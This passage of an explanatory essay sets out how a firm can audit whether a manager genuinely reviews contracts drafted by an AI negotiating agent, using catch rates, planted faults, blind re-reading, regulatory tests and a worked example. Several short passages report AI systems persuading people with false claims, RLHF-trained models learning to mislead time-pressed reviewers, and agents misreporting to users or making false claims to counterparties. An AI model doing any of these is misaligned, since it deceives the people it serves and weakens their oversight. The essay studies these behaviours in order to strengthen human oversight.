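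In the conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

The participants were giving opinions on policy, not agreeing to contracts, and had little to lose by changing their minds. If something similar happens with agreements, it would distort several indicators. A manager who debates a renewal clause with her agent for fourteen minutes, the median length of these conversations, would have a long review time and a good list of questions. She may understand the clause well enough to feel informed and score well on a comprehension test, even though she now believes a false reason for accepting it.

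The AI's persuasive effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people answered again five to ten months later. The contract would still bind the manager after she stopped believing the argument for it, and the firm might then wrongly record her change of mind as surprise.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since it averaged 294 words per message and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A firm could cap the length of its agent's replies, but this would only weaken the persuasion, because those debaters still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. Mitchell and colleagues describe a bias in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. To counter this, the manager could record her opinion of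 the terms before the agent gives its recommendation, although this takes time and works only if she reads the terms.

An agent whose training rewards approval can learn to persuade people without being told to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, human reviewers under a time limit approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

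The experiment is now much weaker evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in it. The software cut the stories the models were asked about so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the automated judge that rewarded the models never saw the stories. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one setting and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers, but the original percentages are no longer a good guide to the size of the effect.

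They still accept that optimising for user feedback creates an incentive to mislead users, and they say this has happened in commercial products. They regard feedback from paid annotators as importantly different. An approver's clicks are user feedback, so a vendor that trains its agent on them takes a risk that both sides of this dispute recognise. A firm can forbid such training in its contract with the vendor, or ask the vendor to reward only agreements that independent readers find acceptable, but it would struggle to verify that the vendor complied.

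### Decisions made before the draft arrives

The firm itself can determine much of the manager's record before she opens a contract. Suppose it concludes 1,000 agreements a year, of which 100 are objectionable, and sends her only the 200 worth more than $10,000. Those include 20 of the objectionable ones, and she stops 14. Her catch rate is an honest 70%, but the other 80 objectionable agreements take effect without any human seeing them. The share of bad agreements that the process stops is:

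share that reaches the approver × catch rate = 20% × 70% = 14%

Sending fewer deals to a human can be sensible, especially as people may miss a larger share of bad terms when those terms are rare. But reporting the 70% without the 14% distorts the indicator. A firm should publish the total number of agreements, the number a human reviewed and the number its tests covered, and independent readers should sample from all 1,000. The firm can check the total against suppliers' invoices, though a contract that hasn't yet cost anything won't appear there.

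Workload has a similar effect. If the manager receives twenty contracts of 6,000 words a day, reading them all at ordinary speed would take more than eight hours. If the firm allows her two hours for approvals, she has six minutes for each contract, enough to read 24% of it. Her short reviews, low quiz scores and missed planted terms would all result from the firm's schedule, though the dashboard would show them under her name. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, and want the organisations that deploy agents to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. However, a replacement reviewer may know less about boxes. The firm could test whether workload is the problem by halving the manager's queue for a few months and checking whether her catch rate rises.

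Bonuses for quick deals make matters worse. If approving a draft takes five minutes and refusing it takes twenty, because she has to write a reason and review a new version, she could approve four drafts in the time it takes to refuse one. She also has less reason to report a surprise, since the report would reveal a term she missed. Crediting refusals as completed work removes the penalty, but it could also encourage unnecessary ones, so the firm would have to track how often she refuses clean drafts.

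### Independent measurement

If the vendor of the agent also runs the approval software, it controls the log that customers use to judge its product. It decides what counts as a refusal, when to start timing a review, and which sessions to discard as errors. A customer can have each entry copied, as soon as it is made, to storage that the vendor can't edit. The log's summaries may already be false when they are copied, so the copy should include the contract, the negotiation transcript and exactly what appeared on the approver's screen.

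The independent person who writes the quiz questions and picks the planted terms should also choose the samples and calculate the results. That person needs access to every agreement, including those that no human reviewed. Even an outside auditor may not want to upset the purchasing department if that department pays them, so the board, or whoever else answers for the firm's losses, should make the appointment. Confidential contracts make this arrangement harder, and a small firm may not be able to afford it.

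Tests should also be unannounced to both the vendor and the manager, although complete secrecy is impossible because somebody has to run them and people talk. A vendor's own evaluation can be misleading even if it is honest, as Pan and colleagues' results show. An agent that negotiates in a laboratory without a user has nobody to misreport to. It also behaves better towards the other side, making false or unsupported claims to it or raising out-of-scope terms in 2.6% of cases without a user and 5.5% with one. The firm should therefore test the agent as the firm uses it, with the approval step switched on.

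The best combination of measures is one that nobody can improve with little effort. If the manager refuses more drafts, her catch rate rises, but so does her false-refusal rate. If she simply waits before approving, only her review time improves. To do well on all three measures, she more or less has to read the drafts and tell good from bad, or get someone else to do it.

An approver might paste every draft into another AI system and copy its verdict. This could give her an excellent catch rate and few false refusals. The firm would be better protected than before, but her scores would measure the AI system's judgment rather than her own. Planting terms that the system is known to miss would show what she adds.

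## Combining the indicators into a judgement

It is better for an auditor to treat the catch rate and the false-refusal rate as the result than to average scores for all five indicators. In an average, a long review time could make up for missed renewal clauses. The other indicators should be used to explain the result, because two approvers who miss the same share of bad agreements may need different help.

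### Five steps

Before looking at any data, the auditor and the firm's board write down which kinds of term the audit covers, which months, and how high the catch rate must be for the firm to rely on human approval as a safeguard. Suppose the box firm chooses 50% for each kind of term. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a conceptual study of AI oversight, recommends keeping a history of every change to such thresholds, so that nobody can adjust them later to get a better result. The audit then has five steps:

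1. Take the refusals, returns and review times from the log.
2. Have independent readers re-read a random sample of agreements.
3. Plant altered terms, especially of the kinds that the re-reading left uncertain.
4. Question the approver about recent agreements, and follow up older ones to look for surprises.
5. Decide, separately for each kind of term.

Re-reading past decisions comes before planting faults because it can't change how the manager reviews. It also shows which faults occur naturally, so the tester can copy them.

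Finally, the firm needs a rule that allows for sampling error. A kind of term passes if the whole confidence interval for its catch rate is above 50%, and fails if the whole interval is below. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. Ahn insists on keeping "undetermined" separate from "no issues" when screening AI systems, and a firm that has tested nothing should likewise not report a pass.

### Re-reading without knowing the decisions

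The readers should be two people who know the business, had no part in the deals and report to the board. They receive 100 agreements drawn at random from those the manager approved, shuffled together with all the drafts she returned. They see only the first version of each that reached her, without comments or any sign of her decision.

Reviewers also need the firm's instructions to the agent and the negotiation record, because a term may be acceptable in return for a lower price. They should not see the agent's summary or recommendation until they have written down their own view. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) points out that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict first is no longer independent of the machine.

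For each agreement, the readers copy out any clause they object to, say what it could cost, and judge whether the firm would delay the deal to get it changed. A buyer would like to improve something in almost every contract, so without the question about delay, one reader may flag a slightly inconvenient delivery slot and the other may ignore it.

The work is slow. If the manager returned 30 drafts, the pile holds 130 contracts, and at 25 minutes for 6,000 words each reader needs about 54 hours. An AI system could read all 1,000 of the year's agreements, but it may miss the same clauses as the negotiating agent, particularly if the two share a model or training data. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this:

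ρ = miss rate on the agent's own faults / miss rate on faults planted independently

A ρ of 1 means the checker finds the agent's faults as well as it finds anyone else's. Suppose the AI reader misses 5 of 50 planted terms (10%) but 6 of the 12 bad terms that human readers find in the agent's drafts (50%). Then ρ is 5, and the firm shouldn't use that system in place of people. The ratio also rises if the planted terms are easier to spot, so both sets should contain the same kinds of term. Ghanem recommends calculating ρ separately for each kind of fault and recalculating it whenever either model changes.

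Human readers make mistakes too, and the auditor can measure them by slipping some planted terms into the pile, along with drafts whose every clause the finance director has already accepted. If readers miss a share m of bad agreements and wrongly flag a share f of good ones, then:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

### When two readers disagree

Suppose the first reader flags 13 of the 100 approved agreements and the second flags 11. They both flag 8 and both pass 84, so they agree on 92. If they had flagged at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 79. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The right way to settle each of the 8 disputed agreements depends on why the readers differ.

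If one reader overlooked the clause, the auditor shows it to them and asks again. If the readers disagree about what it means, a lawyer should decide.

The hardest disputes are about what the firm wants. Both readers may understand that a contract renews for a year at the same price, but one thinks the firm would object and the other thinks it would welcome the supply. Reading the contract more closely won't settle this. Ghanem argues that only the person or organisation a system is for may decide what it ought to do. By the same reasoning, whoever sets purchasing policy should rule on the clause, using a description of what it does and what the supplier gave in return, without knowing whether the manager approved it.

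If the finance director and the head of purchasing also disagree, the firm had no settled position, and it would be unfair to count the agreement against the manager. The auditor can leave the agreement out of the main figures and show how they change if it is included. Each ruling should go on a written list for the next audit, but it shouldn't apply to deals already approved, since the manager could only follow the policy that existed at the time.

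### A thousand agreements

In one year the manager receives 1,000 agreements. She returns 30, of which the readers call 20 objectionable, and in all 20 she objected to the bad term itself. Of the 970 she approved, the readers take 100 at random and, after settling their disputes, find 12 objectionable. The auditor can then fill in the quantities that the refusal rate alone could not supply:

- Objectionable agreements she approved: 12% of 970, or about 116.
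- Base rate: (116 + 20) / 1,000, or about 13.6%.
- Catch rate: 20 / 136, or about 15%.
- False-refusal rate: 10 / (1,000 − 136), or about 1.2%.

Her responsiveness is therefore between 13 and 14 points. She rarely holds up a good deal, but she lets through about 116 bad ones.

The main uncertainty comes from re-reading only 100 of the 970 agreements she approved. Of those 100, 12 were objectionable, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%. That means she approved between 68 and 192 objectionable agreements, and her catch rate is between about 9% and 23%. Re-reading 400 and finding 48 objectionable would narrow the catch rate to between 12% and 18%, but would take four times the work. The firm doesn't need the extra precision, because even 23% is far below its threshold of 50%.

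The readers' disagreements affect the result about as much as the sampling does. Counting only the 8 agreements that both readers flagged at first would give her a catch rate of 20%, while counting all 16 that either flagged would give 11%. Mistakes that both readers make could matter too. If tests show that the readers miss 20% of bad agreements and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, correcting both piles with the formula raises her catch rate to about 21%, but she fails under all three assumptions.

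She doesn't fail equally for every kind of term, though. Suppose each objectionable agreement has one bad term, and they divide like this:

| Kind of term | In the 30 returned drafts | In the 100 re-read | Estimated total she approved | Catch rate | Range from re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the limit | 18 | 1 | 10 | 65% | 25% to 91% |
| Automatic renewal | 1 | 9 | 87 | 1% | 1% to 2% |
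| Anything else | 1 | 2 | 19 | 5% | 1% to 16% |

Renewal fails, and so does the last group. Price is undetermined, because the readers found only one overpriced contract and could easily have found none or four by chance. The planted test can settle whether price passes. The tester alters 25 drafts to exceed the price limit and 25 to renew automatically, and the manager stops 22 of the overpriced drafts and 1 of the renewing ones. Her catch rate for prices is 88%, with an interval of about 70% to 96%, which passes. Her catch rate for renewals is 4%, and the interval reaches only about 20%, so renewal still fails.

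The auditor found that she genuinely approved the prices that year but rubber-stamped everything else the audit covered. An overall catch rate of 15% would have hidden the fact that her approval of the prices was genuine.

### Four approvers with the same refusal rate

Four hypothetical approvers each handle 1,000 contracts of 6,000 words and send back 30. The auditor asks each approver what would happen under particular contracts, such as what the firm would owe if it changed supplier in January. Colleagues who never saw those contracts answer 45% of these questions correctly. The auditor also follows up 50 of the agreements each person approved.

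| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, of 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Returned drafts that were objectionable | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| Objectionable, of 100 approved and re-read | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Median review time | 45 seconds | 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Questions answered correctly | 45% | 48% | 90% | 90% |
| Surprises, of 50 followed up | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

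Ana, Ben and Carla all have a catch rate of 15%, for different reasons.

Ana doesn't read the contracts. Even at 650 words a minute, she could read at most 8% of a contract in 45 seconds, and she knows no more about the contracts than people who never saw them. The auditor should look at her workload before blaming her.

Ben spends long enough on each contract to read every word, but he learns almost nothing about the consequences, and the terms later surprise him. He needs clearer drafts, or a lawyer to read them for him, rather than more time. If the log showed that he opened each contract without scrolling or typing, the auditor might conclude instead that he approves contracts without reading them, as Ana does, and only waits longer first.

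Carla understands the bad terms and approves them, so training her to read contracts wouldn't help. The auditor has to find out whether she lacked the power to refuse or whether she accepted the terms in return for something the readers undervalued.

Dev is probably a good reviewer with a good agent, but the re-reading alone can't show that. Finding no bad agreements in 100 is consistent with a true share of up to about 3.7%, or 36 of the 970 he approved. His catch rate could then be as low as 27 / 63, or 43%, below the firm's threshold. If he also stops 45 of 50 planted terms, his catch rate on those is between about 79% and 96%, and he passes. The better the agent, the more the verdict depends on planted terms.

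### Three published sets of indicators

Several researchers have proposed indicators of whether people really review what an AI agent proposes. None of the three sets here is specific to contracts.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), grades AI agents in banks from T0 to T4 by how much they do alone. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. For an agent to count as T2, the bank's approval log must show that people take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows that people consistently accept proposals by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if the bank has an approval screen.

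Ghanem lists conditions for effective human oversight, with an indicator for each, and Ahn lists what an organisation should check before claiming that human oversight exists.

| | Hsu and colleagues | Ghanem | Ahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and changes | Edit and rejection rates | Override rate against the machine's measured error rate | Rejection and correction rates, with reasons |
| Time | Distribution of times to approval | Median review time against the time available | Time spent on review |
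| Planted faults | Harmless wrong actions, which the tester injects and intercepts | Catch rate over time, and catch rate without the machine's help | Not listed |
| Other evidence | Whether the approver sees exactly what the action will affect | Whether the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's | Training, handling of exceptions, review of individual cases |

Hsu and colleagues' log indicators would misclassify Dev if his agent became nearly perfect, because he would edit and reject almost nothing. His record would start to look reflexive, although his review times would still count in his favour. Hsu and colleagues don't say how slow or varied approvals must be to count as substantive. Of their measures, the "habituation" tests with planted faults are the ones that could distinguish Dev from Ana.

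Ghanem's comparison of the override rate with the error rate is the most useful line in the table. The manager in the worked case overrides 3% of agreements when 13.6% are objectionable, so she must be missing most of them. Ghanem adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is too strict for short records, because a careful reviewer with a good agent may have nothing to refuse. A careless approver could also match the error rate by returning drafts at random, so Ghanem's list needs the seeded faults as well.

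Ahn warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and wants organisations to review individual cases alongside the numbers. For example, an approver could return 300 of 1,000 drafts just to fix the punctuation. In the audit above, the re-readers' notes and the approver's written objections provide the details of individual cases. The main thing missing from Ahn's list is planted faults, without which a reviewer of cases sees only the faults that somebody has already noticed.

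None of the three lists includes a check on whether the reviewer understood the particular item, so none would distinguish Ben from Carla. Ghanem and Ahn report no experiments, and Hsu and colleagues have circulated their draft for comment. The lists are proposals, and nobody has shown that firms that score well on them stop more bad deals.

Hsu and colleagues' profiles expire after a set period, or earlier if something material changes, such as the model behind the agent. An audit of human approval should expire in the same way, since a new agent may hide different terms or write more reassuring summaries.

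### What regulators require

Data-protection regulators have the most developed tests for rubber-stamping, but their rules cover only decisions about people. The rules could apply when an agent negotiates someone's pay, rent or loan, but not when it orders cardboard boxes.

In the UK, the regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Since February 2026, the UK's data-protection law has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may still take such decisions, but if they affect someone significantly, it must give them information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO set out its reading of the new rules in draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*,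 a law firm's summary, the draft treats human involvement as meaningful only if the person:

- reviews the decision while it can still change;
- has the power to alter the outcome;
- has enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- takes the relevant information into account.

This must happen for every decision. Organisations should also record how and when the person was involved.

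The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. It also reported that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027. The final version seems to have been delayed. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Firms should therefore treat the four conditions as a draft.

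The ICO also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the resulting report, concludes that in practice they were making solely automated ones. In its case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can see the score and every answer. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections rubber stamps even though a human clicked the button, while a green candidate in the same process may receive a real review.

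This is the same pattern as when approval is genuine for the price but not for the renewal. An auditor who checked only the successful candidates would conclude that the review was careful, just as an auditor who checked only overpriced drafts would conclude that the purchasing manager was careful.

The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered many uses besides recruitment, so it doesn't directly contradict the recruitment study, but the employers in that study also believed that they had human oversight.

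A reviewer's rate of agreement with the machine is not enough to judge the review. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Dev would not be flagged, because he could produce his review times, quiz answers and planted-term results.

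Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation similarly restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that buys boxes isn't on the high-risk list, but one that settles individual workers' pay and conditions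 for an employer might be.

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, so a system can satisfy it even if Ana never uses her power to override her agent and her approvals are worthless. The ICO's test goes further by requiring the person to actually consider the decision. But neither sets a minimum catch rate, so someone who conscientiously reviews every case and misses 85% of the bad ones could satisfy both.

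### When light review is reasonable

Many people who approve an agent's work quickly would say that they are being sensible, and the arithmetic can support them. Reading a contract is worthwhile if:

base rate × catch rate × average loss > cost of reading

Suppose reading an agreement carefully takes half an hour of the manager's time, which costs $30, and catches 90% of bad terms. Suppose also that a missed bad term costs $500 on average. If 1% of agreements are bad, reading one saves $4.50 on average, so reading is worthwhile only when more than about 6.7% are bad. If a missed term would cost $19,000, the price of an unwanted second year of boxes, reading is worthwhile when more than 1 agreement in 570 is bad.

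Experienced users of AI agents seem to choose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found this in interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct instead of reading all of it. The developers also do much of their oversight before the agent starts, by restricting what it can do and agreeing a plan with it. A light final check may therefore be part of a more thorough process.

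Ghanem goes further and predicts that, when there are many actions to approve, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Ghanem hasn't tested this hypothesis, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which participants became less vigilant over a session.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, it depends on a base rate that the approver usually doesn't know. She may have only the vendor's word that the agent is reliable, while the re-reading in the worked case might show that 13.6% of its drafts are bad. Second, the shortcuts can fail, as the silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed.

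The second is that the firm still records a human approval. If nobody intends to read the contracts, it would be more accurate to say that the firm has delegated the decision to the agent. Hsu and colleagues' grading has this effect, since reflexive approval moves an agent from T2 to T3 whatever the software settings are. The ICO gives employers the same choice, either to involve a person properly in each decision or to accept that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards.

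If the box firm called this delegation, it would protect itself differently. Its software would stop the agent from accepting a price above 40 cents, a renewal clause or a total above a set amount. That would block the renewals that the manager let through and, if they all broke the 40-cent limit, the overpriced drafts that she caught. The firm would also restrict the agent to deals that the firm can cancel cheaply. Ghanem makes reversibility the main condition for letting a machine act without approval, and many contracts don't meet it. Independent readers would keep checking a sample, and the person who set the limits would answer for the results.

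The manager would no longer catch the occasional odd clause that no limit anticipated, but she would have more time for the contracts she still reviews. If she has 100 hours a year for approvals, she can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 contracts. If the firm delegates the 800 smallest and most easily cancelled, she can spend half an hour on each of the other 200, which is enough to read all 6,000 words. The firm could then tell its customers and its insurer that a person reviews 200 agreements a year and that software limits govern the rest. That is less reassuring than a human signature on all 1,000, but an auditor could confirm it.
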